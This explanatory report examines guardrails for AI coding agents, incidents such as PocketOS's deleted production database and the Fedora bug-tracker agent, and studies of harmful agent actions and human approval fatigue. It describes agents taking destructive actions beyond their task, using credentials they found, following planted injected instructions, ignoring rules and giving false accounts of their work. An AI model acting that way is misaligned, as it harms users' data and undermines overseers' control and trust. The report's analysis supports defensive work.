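# Third-party guardrails for AI agents that act on real systems: what they check, where they fail, and how they relate to human approval

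## What stands between an AI agent and the system it changes?

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by choosing actions and taking them through software tools, which may run commands on a computer, query a database or edit records in an online service. The most widely used agents write software. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports that products such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor have millions of users, and that an agent may carry out hundreds of file operations and shell commands with the privileges of the person who started it. Some of those commands have destroyed data that people needed.

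A guardrail is a check outside the agent's own reasoning that can allow, refuse, change, escalate or undo an action. When someone other than the agent's maker supplies or runs it, it is a third-party guardrail. (The word often means something else, a filter on what a chatbot writes. Those filters have little bearing on deleted databases. Arnav Garg of the security company Rubrik, whom IT Brew's *Agentic AI* quotes, locates the failures behind recent agent incidents in tools, configuration and the network path.)

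### The path of one request

Suppose a developer types "remove the old test database" to an agent that can reach her company's database server. The server holds three databases: `shop`, `shop_test` and `shop_test_2024`.

Her sentence goes to the model, along with any standing instructions and a list of the available tools. The model cannot act on the server directly. It can only produce output, such as a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments. Here the call might name `delete_database` and give the argument `shop_test_2024`. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, describes the exchange in five steps. The application sends the model a request with the list of tools, the model returns a tool call, the application runs the corresponding code, the application sends the result back, and the model then answers or issues another call.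 The harness is the program that does the application's part for an agent.

The harness or the tool logs in to the database server with a credential, which is a password, key or token that identifies an account. The server checks whether that account is allowed to delete databases. If it is, the server deletes `shop_test_2024`.

The developer never said which database was old. The model decided that early on the path, where her sentence was still available. The server receives a delete statement and a valid credential, exactly as it would if she had typed the statement herself. It does not receive the words "old" and "test". Information about the actual effect becomes available only later on the path. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent that builds a project containing a malicious dependency. The approval prompt shows an ordinary build command, but the build script reads the user's private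 key and changes the user's command-line configuration. By default, no single point on the path has both the user's intention and the actual effect, which is a good reason to check in more than one place.

### An instruction is a request

The earliest place to intervene is the text that goes into the model. The developer or her employer can write "never delete anything outside the test server". This helps and takes little effort. But an instruction is only more input to the model, so it makes a forbidden tool call less likely, not impossible.

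Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. In 56 of them, the model failed to follow an explicit instruction. The model had the instruction and ignored it in 38 reports, and in 28, some of which overlap with the 38, the harness had dropped the instruction from the model's input when it condensed a long session to save space. A more obedient model would not have helped in those 28. In 21 reports, the model followed instructions that an attacker had planted in a file or web page the agent read. These counts can't be used to calculate a rate of disobedience, because people don't file reports when an agent follows its instructions.

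Unlike an instruction to the model, a rule in the harness can block an action even when the model attempts it. If a rule refuses every call to `delete_database`, the model can still produce the call, but the harness checks it against the rule and does not run it. It makes no difference whether the model agreed with the rule, forgot it or was tricked. Anthropic explains in its Claude Code documentation that the harness enforces permission rules, while instructions shape only what the model tries to do. Ariel Assaraf, chief executive of the monitoring company Coralogix, makes the same point in Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do*: "A system prompt can describe a boundary. It cannot enforce one." His company builds such enforcement, so he has an interest, but he describes the mechanism correctly.

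A check can enforce rules only on the traffic that passes through it. According to a University of Vermont guide, Claude Code can reach the same files through its built-in file tools or the shell, and a control on one path does not automatically cover the other.

### Where else a check can act

**The harness** has the user's words, the session history and the proposed call, which is more context than any other place on the path has. Harness makers ship their own checks, and some let outsiders add more. Claude Code has "hooks", which Anthropic describes as handlers that run at set points in a session, including just before a tool call. A hook can be a script on the same machine or a web service run by another company.

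**A gateway** is a separate program between the harness and the tools. In the version Assaraf describes, the gateway checks every proposed action against the agent's identity, the target, the environment, the sensitivity of the data and the current authorisation, and the agent never holds unrestricted credentials. Restricting credentials matters more than the checks, because the agent can bypass the gateway if it can get the database password elsewhere, such as from a configuration file.

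Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI applications to connect to outside services, which makes it an obvious place for a gateway. MCP tools can carry labels that mark them as read-only or destructive, and the protocol treats a tool with no labels as potentially harmful. The labels are only hints. A post from the Model Context Protocol (2026) project explains that whoever runs an untrusted server can mark a tool read-only and have it delete files anyway, so real guarantees have to come from elsewhere. TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* reports that the protocol cannot enforce consent or tool safety by itself, and that its specification leaves both to the programs at each end. The Model Context Protocol specification also uses "SHOULD" when it recommends having a person who can deny tool calls,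 while the same page uses "MUST" for requirements.

**Permissions on the database** do not depend on anything upstream. The guiding principle, which security engineers call least privilege, is to give an agent only the access its task needs. If the agent's account can delete only databases whose names begin with `shop_test`, it cannot delete `shop`, even if the model makes a mistake. It can still delete `shop_test`, which the team may be using. Least privilege is weakest when the task is itself a deletion, because the agent then needs the dangerous permission. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a guidance sheet from the US National Security Agency, makes the similar but more general point that authentication and authorisation remain necessary around agents but do not adequately address the new risks.

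**A sandbox** limits which files, networks or services a program can reach. The operating system applies the limit to a command and every process it starts, so it holds even when the model has gone wrong. Lecture slides from UT Austin pair the sandbox, which determines what the agent can touch, with approval, which determines when it must ask. Zhong and colleagues compared six harnesses and found that three (Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot) leave the sandbox off until the user turns it on. Codex CLI and Cursor turn it on but offer to rerun a failed command without it, and OpenCode has no sandbox. In the developer's case, a sandbox protects her laptop but does little to protect the database. It has to allow a connection to the database server for the task to succeed, and once the connection is open, the delete statement goes through.

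**Backups** come last. They don't prevent the action, but they let someone restore what it removed, provided the agent's credential cannot also delete the backups.

### What a check can decide

A check that runs before an action can allow it, refuse it, change it, or escalate it, which means leaving the decision to a person.

Real products vary the list a little. A hook in Claude Code can return allow, deny, ask or defer, where "defer" pauses a run until the program that launched it supplies an answer. When several hooks disagree, a denial overrides the other results. If a hook returns nothing, the call still has to pass the ordinary permission rules. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) presents an open-source guardrail of the same name, with the verdicts allow, warn, block and review. As Yang defines them, an action runs after allow or warn, but not after block or review. A buyer could easily miss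 that a warning about deleting `shop` does not stop the deletion.

Changing an action is the least familiar option. A hook can rewrite the arguments of a tool call before the harness runs it. An organisation could use this to turn "delete this database" into "rename this database and block access to it", then delete the database a month later if nobody complains. The order of rewriting and review matters. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a second AI model reviews actions in the user's place, and Claude Code can deny a call that a hook has rewritten, because the reviewer judged the original.

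The check itself can break. It "fails open" if the action then proceeds and "fails closed" if it does not. Yang built AgentTrust to return "review" if an internal error occurs or its optional AI judge is unreachable. Claude Code can fail open or closed, depending on how the hook is set up. If the hook relies on an MCP server that is not connected, Claude Code reports an error and lets the call proceed. If the hook is a callback in Anthropic's developer kit and times out, Claude Code blocks the call.

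### Reversible and irreversible actions

An action is reversible if someone can restore the system to its previous state at a cost and within a time the owner can accept. This depends on the system's surroundings as much as on the command. Deleting `shop_test_2024` an hour after a backup loses an hour of changes, while running the same command on a server without backups loses everything.

An action is destructive if it deletes, overwrites or corrupts data that someone needs. Many destructive actions are reversible, such as overwriting a file that has an earlier version on record, while an email to a customer destroys nothing but can't be unsent. The four behavioural labels in MCP cover whether a tool changes anything, whether the change is destructive, whether repeating the call is safe and whether the tool reaches outside parties, but not whether anyone can undo the result.

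Zhong and colleagues examined incidents and demonstrated attacks, and could establish what happened afterwards in some of them. Of those, 31% were easy to recover from, 29% took substantial effort, and 40% were wholly or partly permanent. People are more likely to report serious damage than minor problems, so the 40% is probably too high for agent mistakes in general. It is still high enough to show that being able to undo an agent's actions is not sufficient protection.

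In Assaraf's scheme, read-only queries within an approved scope run automatically, reversible changes get tighter checks, and irreversible or far-reaching ones need a person. This is sensible, but it requires knowing which actions are reversible at the moment. That may depend on whether last night's backup ran, which can't be determined from the command alone.

### Independent of what?

"Third-party" suggests independence, and three different things can go by that name.

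A check is independent of the model's reasoning if its outcome does not depend on what the agent's model concludes or remembers. It is independent of the agent's process and credentials if it runs somewhere the agent cannot alter, under an account the agent does not hold. The term "third-party" literally refers only to independence from the supplier, which means that someone other than the agent's maker wrote or operates the check.

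AgentTrust is independent of the agent in some ways but not others. Its author, Yang, is an independent researcher, so the supplier is separate from the makers of the agents it guards. Its 170 policy rules do not depend on the agent's model. But it runs inside the agent's own process and, as Yang acknowledges, does not address attackers who already control that process. Yang also offers it as an MCP server. MCP tools are designed for the model to call, so if an installer adds the guardrail as another tool and nothing forces the call, the check runs only if the model calls it.

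Sharing a process is a weakness in practice as well as in theory. Claude Code accepts plugins called "mods" that run within it and may well come from third parties. According to Anthropic, a mod can approve a call that one of the user's deny rules refuses if the machine has no centrally managed settings and the user isn't on a Team or Enterprise login.

| Check | Independent of the model's reasoning | Independent of the agent's process and credentials | Independent of the agent's supplier |
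|---|---|---|---|
| Permission rule in Claude Code | Yes | No | No |
| AgentTrust, running in-process | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hook that consults another company's web service | Yes | In part: the service decides elsewhere, but the harness has to obey | Yes |
| Database account without the right to delete | Yes | Yes, if the agent can reach no stronger credential | Yes |

The database account does best on all three counts, and it is decades older than AI agents. But the developer can't use this check, because she did want a database deleted.

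## What happened when agents destroyed data or altered records?

The developer in the example wanted a database deleted, and the risk was that the agent would delete the wrong one. In two of the best-known data losses, nobody had asked the agent to delete anything.

### A rule to ask first, with nothing to enforce it

Replit is a service on which an AI agent builds and runs applications. In July 2025 its agent destroyed the production database (the live one, with the real data) of a user, Jason Lemkin. According to Bytebase's *How to Prevent an AI Agent From Dropping Your Production Database*, which relies on Lemkin's own timeline, he had declared a freeze on changes, put it in writing and told the agent always to ask first. Bytebase's diagnosis is that the freeze was only an instruction, and nothing checked database statements when they ran. This looks right, although Bytebase sells database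 controls and so benefits from that conclusion.

The second case is better documented because both the customer, PocketOS, and the hosting company, Railway, published accounts. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database, which was stored on a volume (a virtual disk) at Railway.

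Crane, the founder of PocketOS, wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* while the data was still missing. He says the agent was doing a routine job in the company's test environment when it ran into a credential mismatch, which it tried to fix by deleting a storage volume. The deletion required an API token, a credential that lets a program call Railway's service, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also delete volumes. A single request, which Crane says took nine seconds, deleted the production data and the backups attached to it.

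Crane then asked the agent why it had done this. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, and that it had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. It also quoted a standing rule against destructive commands that the user has not requested. Crane calls this a confession, which is too strong. A model asked to explain an earlier action writes a plausible explanation from the record of the session, and that explanation may not be what caused the action. The rule is also narrower than Crane's argument requires. It covers destructive commands in git, the program developers use to record versions of their code, so someone reading it literally could conclude that it did not apply to deleting a cloud volume.

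A better-worded rule would still have left the model to determine when to request approval. A gate holds the request until a person answers, regardless of what the model has concluded. PocketOS had the instruction but, according to Crane, no gate between the agent and the volume.

Railway did have something close to one, but only in its web dashboard, which asks people to confirm a deletion and then waits 48 hours before carrying it out. The agent used Railway's API, the interface for programs, which deleted data immediately. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives Railway's side and explains that automated deployment scripts had long relied on authenticated API calls running at once. A customer who had lost a volume on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS did, asked for help on Railway's forum. In that thread, Railway's *Postgress volume lost* (2026),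 an employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, that the API documentation warned of this, and that the 48-hour window covered only the dashboard.

Crane wants services to demand a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself. His examples are typing the volume's name, a text message and an email. Typing the name does not meet that requirement, since an agent can do it as easily as a person can. A text message to Crane's phone would have met it, and so would an email, unless the agent could read his mail.

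Cursor might also have had a gate. Crane quotes its documentation as advertising guardrails that can stop commands from damaging production systems. He does not say how he had set Cursor's approval prompts, which matters a good deal in dividing the blame, because a user who turns the prompts off removes the gate himself. Gates can also be faulty. In a December 2025 case that Crane cites, a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in the enforcement of "Plan Mode", which is supposed to keep the agent from changing anything until the user approves. The user had typed an order to run nothing, and the agent acknowledged it and then ran more commands.

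### Where the two PocketOS accounts differ

Abdelwahab confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume, and that the API carried out the deletion immediately. Crane is the only source for the nature of the job, the credential mismatch, the purpose of the token, the project's rules and what the agent wrote afterward. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

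The accounts disagree about whether Railway's tokens could be limited. Crane writes that they could not and that each was in effect a master key. Abdelwahab writes that a token could cover a whole account, one workspace or one project (down to a single environment), and that outside applications had a separate scheme in which the user granted permissions one by one. The token in this case had the widest scope. He concedes that the process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest path gave too much access.

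Crane and Abdelwahab can both be largely right. Abdelwahab describes three kinds of token that differ in where they work, but he mentions none that can change domains without also being able to delete volumes. His account therefore contradicts Crane's complaint that tokens could not be limited by environment, but not Crane's complaint that they could not be limited by operation. A token restricted to the test environment would probably have prevented the loss of the production data, but it could not have managed the live product's domains, which may be why Crane needed a broader one.

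Crane and Abdelwahab also disagree about the backups. Railway's documentation, as Crane quotes it, warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and he infers that Railway stored them on the same volume. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion cascaded to the backups but only made them look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate disaster copies at another site. The difference did not help PocketOS in the first days. It restored a three-month-old backup, and on the Saturday its customers had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the customers rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible.

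On 27 April Crane announced that Railway had recovered PocketOS's data, apparently in full according to Tom's Hardware. Many retellings rely on his first post, which predates the recovery, so they often describe the loss as permanent. The outage lasted several days, and PocketOS could not have counted on getting the data back. Railway has since made deletions through the API wait 48 hours, as on the dashboard, and has delayed the deletion of backups as well. These delays apply to every caller, including agents whose instructions don't mention them.

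### GPT-5.6 Sol and the home directory

PocketOS had no gate at the point that mattered. In the deletions of July 2026, the gates existed and were off.

The investor Matt Shumer reported that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, deleted most of the files in his Mac's home directory, the folder that holds a user's documents and settings, before he noticed and stopped it. Codex can run GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, which summarises his report, Codex was doing a clean-up in Ultra, a highly autonomous mode in which it can hand work to subordinate agents. A subordinate agent assigned to review got the location of the home directory wrong in a delete command. The extent of the damage and the sequence of events rest on Shumer's account.

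OpenAI investigated what it called a handful of such reports, and Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, published the findings (quoted in Willison, 2026). The deletions most commonly happened when the user had given Codex full access, without the sandbox or Auto-review (OpenAI's model-based reviewer), and the model tried to redefine `$HOME` to point to a temporary directory but then deleted `$HOME` by mistake.

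The variable `$HOME` holds the location of the user's home directory, where many programs look for their settings. An agent that wants to test something without disturbing those settings can point `$HOME` to an empty temporary folder and delete that folder afterwards. This is safe as long as `$HOME` still points to the temporary folder when the delete command runs. Sottiaux does not explain exactly what went wrong, but a change to the variable made for one command does not automatically carry over to the next. If the change has lapsed, the same delete command removes the real home directory. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* says the model accidentally cleared the variable, which would be harmless in itself; the damage comes from deleting the folder that the variable names.

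According to OpenAI, deletion was a legitimate part of this agent's job and only the target was wrong, whereas the PocketOS agent pursued a goal nobody had set. An instruction such as "ask before doing anything destructive" may not catch this kind of error, because the model treated the target as its own temporary folder. A sandbox that kept the agent from writing to the rest of the home directory would have blocked the deletion without having to judge the agent's intentions.

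The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports OpenAI's position that the deletions are extremely rare but should not happen even in the unprotected mode. OpenAI did not blame users who had switched the protection off. The explanation may be incomplete, because a mix-up over `$HOME` does not account for the complaints of deleted production databases that Techzine mentions. Sottiaux wrote only that his three conditions were the most common pattern.

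Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* (2026) quotes the three remedies he announced: a revised developer message, efforts to guide more users towards safer permission settings, and additional safeguards in the harness. The developer message gives the model standing instructions, so it is the same kind of measure as the rules PocketOS already had. Safer settings help users who accept them, but only safeguards in the harness can stop a destructive command when a user keeps full access. 0dev's *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* gives the same cause, the reuse of variables such as `$HOME` in temporary clean-up commands, and reports that OpenAI has since acted to fix it.

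### What OpenAI had measured beforehand

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company's report on testing the model, describes a test for accidental destruction of data. The card is dated 9 July, a week before Willison quoted Sottiaux's explanation. OpenAI planted a user's changes and data in the environment where the model had to do a task, and measured whether the model finished without overwriting them.

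Sol scored 0.83 for avoiding overwrites, compared with 0.88 for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. The two smaller models in the family, Terra and Luna, scored 0.81 and 0.73. On a second score, which required both avoiding overwrites and completing the task correctly, Sol and GPT-5.5 tied at 0.44, while Terra scored 0.37 and Luna 0.32.

If these figures are shares of the tests, Sol overwrote data it should have left alone in about 17 of every 100 tests, compared with about 12 for GPT-5.5. In roughly 39 of every 100, Sol left that data alone but failed the task. An agent that does nothing would get a perfect avoidance score, so that score means little without the second.

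None of this measures how often agents delete data in ordinary use. OpenAI deliberately placed the data where a careless model would run into it, and most real sessions are not set up that way. The test also concerns overwriting a user's work during a task, which is different from wiping a home directory, so a good score would not have ruled out the `$HOME` error.

The card contains a hint of the later problems. OpenAI had tested and released earlier models with extra prompting that urged caution, but it dropped that prompting for GPT-5.6 after training the models to avoid overwrites while working more independently. The card's wording suggests that GPT-5.5 scored 0.88 with the cautious prompt. If so, the training recovered most but not all of the prompt's effect. The card also reports that GPT-5.6 is more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks, including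 by taking actions the user had not asked for, though the absolute rates are low.

### Permitted edits and a damaged record

Nothing was deleted from the bug tracker of Fedora, a version of the Linux operating system maintained by volunteers and Red Hat employees. The tracker is the shared record of what is broken, who is working on it and whether it is fixed.

On 27 May 2026 Adam Williamson, who works on quality assurance for Fedora, wrote to a Fedora mailing list about a contributor's account that appeared to be under the control of an AI agent trying to resolve bugs. The agent had assigned dozens of bugs to the account, although the account's owner maintained none of the affected software and so could not fix anything in Fedora. It had closed some bugs as soon as it sent a proposed fix to the software's original developers, long before any fix reached Fedora's users. It had closed others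 as not being bugs, in some cases with a comment that more or less repeated the reporter's description. In one report it stated firmly that the problem was in the firmware and recommended installing a driver, which Williamson considered difficult and potentially harmful. LWN.net's *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* calls such replies fabricated, and It's FOSS's *An AI Agent Infiltrated Fedora's Bug Tracker and Wreaked Havoc* describes the fixes as hallucinated.

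The agent had an ordinary contributor's access. Contributors routinely reassign bugs, close them and comment on them, and the tracker permitted each edit. A guardrail that checked only whether the account was allowed to make each edit would have approved them all. The damage came from the information in the edits. Other people leave a bug alone if the tracker lists someone as working on it, and they stop looking into it if it is listed as fixed. Either entry can be false even when the tracker is working correctly.

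The agent also got an incorrect fix into Anaconda, the program that installs Fedora. It answered the maintainers' objections with generated justifications until, in Williamson's description, they overwhelmed a maintainer into accepting the fix. Human approval was required here, but it did not stop the change. A member of the Anaconda team wrote that the account had first looked like an eager newcomer and that its replies had been a bit odd but plausible. He was reminded of the attack on the software package xz, in which a contributor built up trust with harmless changes before inserting a malicious one. Williamson found nothing outright malicious in this case.

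Williamson dates the first suspicious change to April and the first reassignment to 12 May, so the agent was regularly active for at least two weeks before he noticed. He repaired the damage by hand, going through everything the account had done in the tracker that year, correcting each affected bug and following the links to other projects. Restoring an old status is quick because a tracker keeps a history, but working out which statuses were wrong took someone who knew the project. The repairs could not recover the time maintainers had spent reviewing the submissions, or undo anything a reporter had done because of bad advice. Fedora later revoked the account's group privileges, according to LWN.net.

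The harm to the tracker is documented, but who ran the agent remains unclear. The account's owner replied that someone had stolen his credentials. Williamson thought a machine might have written that reply. He did not claim to know whether the owner was telling the truth, the owner had been running the agent all along, or an intruder still controlled the account and was writing the emails.

Before the question of stolen credentials came up, Williamson had asked the operator to stop the agent from assigning bugs, changing their status or posting confident advice without review by a competent person. The request works only if the operator complies. The tracker could enforce part of it by blocking the assignment of bugs to anyone without the rights to fix them, but it could not so easily enforce the part about confident advice.

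### What 290 reports have in common

These four cases were chosen because they are notorious, so they are a poor basis for generalising. Zhong and colleagues presented a study at the operating-systems conference SOSP in 2026 that covers many more cases, but only those in which agents misused files. The study period ended in March 2026, before the events at PocketOS, in Fedora and with Sol.

Of the 290 reports, 205 came from GitHub, where users and developers post problems with software. The rest came from social media (31), product forums (25), blogs (18) and the US government's National Vulnerability Database (11). Claude Code accounts for 97 of the reports, Codex for 61 and Cursor for 37. The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly requested the destructive action.

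They then sorted the 290 reports by how much had actually happened. In 158, the harm was confirmed. Another 49 demonstrated a way to cause harm, and 83 described a flaw without showing that it had any effect. The study's figures on damage use only the first two groups, which total 207 reports, and leave out those where the relevant fact was unknown.

The researchers analysed 100 reports by hand to develop a set of labels, then had an AI agent label all 290. They compared its labels with their own on the first 100, reviewed its output and refined the definitions as they went. This method is sensible, but they don't report how often the agent and the humans agreed, so differences of a few percentage points are too small to rely on.

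Overwriting was the most common kind of damage, at 44%. Agents replaced working code with placeholders, emptied files or replaced real data with generated data. Deletion made up 39% and leaked secrets 17%. In 42% of the reports, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on, to system files, personal files or credentials. In a case much like Sol's error, an agent trying to delete a file named `~` deleted the home directory, because the command line also uses that character as shorthand for the home directory.

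How agents reacted afterwards bears on whether they can be relied on to report the harm they cause. Where the reaction was known, 68% carried on as if nothing had happened, 21% acknowledged the harm and apologised, and 11% gave a false account, such as invented test results or recovery steps. Among users whose awareness was known, 83% noticed the harm at once and 10% noticed later. The remaining 8% had not noticed, typically because the harm was a silent leak that a security researcher had uncovered.

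Loss was permanent in 40% of cases. In 23% of cases, everything affected was lost, such as personal files without a backup. In the other 17%, only part of it was lost, such as work the user had not yet saved to version control. Some harm cannot be undone even in principle, such as an attacker learning a password, although the owner can replace the password.

The researchers traced causes to the model that chose the action, the harness that ran it and the user who was supposed to review it.

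| Where the cause lay | Reports | Main kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 168 | Wrong action (130), unfollowed instruction (56), instructions planted by an attacker (21) |
| Harness | 218 | Guardrail that failed (147), policy too rigid for the task (130) |
| User review | 105 | Everything approved automatically (80), prompt that did not show the effect (31) |

The three totals add up to 491, so the average report has about 1.7 of these causes. The subordinate counts also overlap. A single loss may involve a model that misread the task, a filter that did not recognise the command and a user who had turned approval off, in which case it makes little sense to single out one of them as the cause.

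Among the 130 wrong actions, the model pursued a different goal from the user's in 76 reports, as the agent did at PocketOS. It exceeded the scope of the task in 50 and used a tool incorrectly in 27. Guardrails failed mostly in two ways. In 77 reports, the harness had protected its built-in file tools, but the agent did the same thing through the command line. In 52, a filter checked a command's wording and missed its effect. In another 41, the sandbox blocked legitimate work or left valuable files exposed inside its limits.

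Rigid policy leads to the other problems. One Cursor user switched off delete protection because it was stopping the agent from cleaning up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Similarly, in many of the 80 cases of automatic approval, users faced hundreds of prompts in a session and stopped reading them.

The sample is probably skewed towards harness flaws, so the counts of 218 for harnesses and 168 for models do not show that harnesses are the bigger problem. Seven in ten reports come from GitHub, where people complain about software and are likely to describe what it should have prevented. The 83 flaws without demonstrated impact probably add to the skew, because people can report a gap in a filter before any model has run into it. The overlap between the two counts is still informative. Most reports involve a harness that could have stopped the action and did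 not, and that would be worth fixing even if models erred half as often.

### Why the reports give no rate

The study can't be used to calculate the rate of harmful sessions because it has only a partial count of them and no count of all sessions.

The 158 confirmed incidents include only those that someone noticed, attributed to an agent, thought worth writing up and posted where the researchers looked. If one incident in ten met those conditions, there were about 1,600 in the period, and if one in a thousand did, there were about 158,000. The reports contain no evidence for choosing between these figures. The proportion surely also varies with the kind of harm, since a file that an agent silently cut short may never be noticed.

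The same gap makes comparisons between products unreliable. Claude Code appears in 97 reports and Cursor in 37. The difference could mean that Claude Code does more damage, that more people use it, that they use it for riskier work, or that its users report problems on GitHub more readily. A rise in reports from one year to the next would be just as hard to interpret, because the number of users has grown quickly.

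The companies that run these agents are better placed to estimate how often this happens. OpenAI can count Codex sessions, and it may well have a number in mind when it calls the Sol deletions extremely rare. It would still have to identify the harmful deletions, which is difficult because the same command can be wanted in one case and unwanted in another. But even a rough figure, published with the method used, would be more useful to a prospective user than another hundred public reports.

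## Why is human approval not enough on its own?

People approved some of the harmful actions in these cases. A maintainer accepted the incorrect fix to Fedora's installer. In 31 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, the approval prompt did not show users what a command would do. At PocketOS, according to Crane, the agent acted on the volume without any approval prompt.

Human approval means that a person must accept or refuse a proposed action before it runs. Suppose the developer's agent proposes to delete `shop_test_2024`, and the harness waits for her answer. This protects her only if five conditions hold. The request must reach her rather than be approved automatically by a setting. It must show the deletion's real effect, including whether anything else uses that database. She must pay attention to it. She must know enough to judge whether this is the database she meant.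 Finally, the action that runs must be the one she approved.

### Requests that never reach a person

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users can write rules that let certain commands run without a prompt. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, as of June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written such a rule for shell commands. It also reports that 5% allow every shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python, but does not make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. An interpreter runs any program it is given, and a Python program can delete files as easily as a shell command can, so a user who allows all Python commands has in practice allowed everything.

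Many users also turn off approval prompts, so even those who would read a request carefully may never see it. At some point, 62% of users had either turned on the mode that skips prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode.

On 14 August, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. An AI reviewer now decides most requests in those sessions. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user.

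### What the prompt shows

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) analysed 59 academic papers, 21 agent products and 26 security plug-ins, up to April 2026. It relied on public documentation for the products, so it may have missed some internal checks. Fifteen of the 21 products ask for approval while the agent is running.

Approval prompts vary in how much they show the user. The agent product Manus gives almost no context by default, and Claude Code shows the raw command. Some products show a diff, with the old and new lines side by side, when an agent wants to edit a file, and a few ask the user to approve a whole plan. Wang and colleagues found that these fuller displays go with the rarer kinds of request, while the everyday prompt is a single line of raw command.

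An approval prompt that shows only the raw command often leaves out what the user needs to know to judge it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents adapted from the company's internal log. In one, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. A prompt for that action would have shown an ordinary command with a job identifier, from which the user could not have told that the job might belong to someone else. In another, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work in a code repository), and the agent moved to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on one machine.

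A person asked to approve a command can't always tell from its text whether it will destroy anything. For example, `git reset --hard` returns a project to its last recorded version and discards any edits made since then, so it destroys nothing if there are none. Anthropic now gives its automatic reviewer the state of the repository before such a command runs. A human approver needs that information just as much.

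### Whether anyone reads it

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention when a person receives many approval requests. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it properly, and it can affect even the first request of the day. Both lead to careless approvals, but reducing the number of requests helps only with fatigue.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied how software practitioners decide whether to approve permission requests. They interviewed 18 practitioners and used the answers to write a survey, in which 107 people answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one description of their habits, and 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them and 20.6% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

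In the interviews, one practitioner worried about permissions at first, then stopped caring because the requests kept resembling earlier ones. Another complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeats the purpose of a tool meant to save time. Some relaxed after an agent had performed reliably several times, as did 31.8% of survey respondents. The interviews don't establish whether this was automation bias or a sensible response to a good record.

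The researchers recruited volunteers through their own contacts and online communities, so the percentages don't describe practitioners in general. The percentages also depend on people judging their own carefulness accurately. In a preliminary study of 12 people, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that users could describe lapses in their oversight but might not recognise them as they happened. The share who actually read carefully is therefore probably lower than the 47.7% who say they do.

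Skimming would matter less if people skimmed only the harmless requests. Salerno and colleagues found some sign of this, since 76.6% of respondents said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. But Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 and found that 64% often approve at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The share for each kind ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services. Destructive commands were among the seven, so at least 21% of developers often approve them without close review.

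Developers who review code carefully were not clearly more careful about approving agents' actions. Among those who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61% often approve some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavier users probably hear of more incidents and face more prompts, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This does not show that reading about incidents makes people careless. People who follow such news may simply be franker about their habits, and one of Salerno's interviewees reported becoming more cautious after hearing "horror stories".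 Still, the survey gives employers little reason to expect that emailing developers about the risks will fix the problem.

### What a 97% approval rate can show

The most quoted evidence of approval fatigue is the share of Claude Code's permission prompts that users accept. Anthropic first put it at 93%, then at 97% in August 2026. A high acceptance rate alone can't prove that people have stopped checking what they approve.

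An approval rate alone doesn't show how well a person catches harmful requests, because it also depends on how often the agent makes them. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful. A perfect reviewer refuses only those 10 and approves 99%. A reviewer who reads nothing and refuses 30 requests at random approves 97%, and most likely stops none of the harmful ones. The rise from 93% to 97% could therefore mean that users became less attentive or that agents behaved better.

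Anthropic concedes that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. It reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval and 3% of individual permission requests, which shows that the same people are willing to refuse. But a plan gives users a whole approach to disagree with, while a request to list the files in a folder does not, so some of the gap would exist even if users read everything in full.

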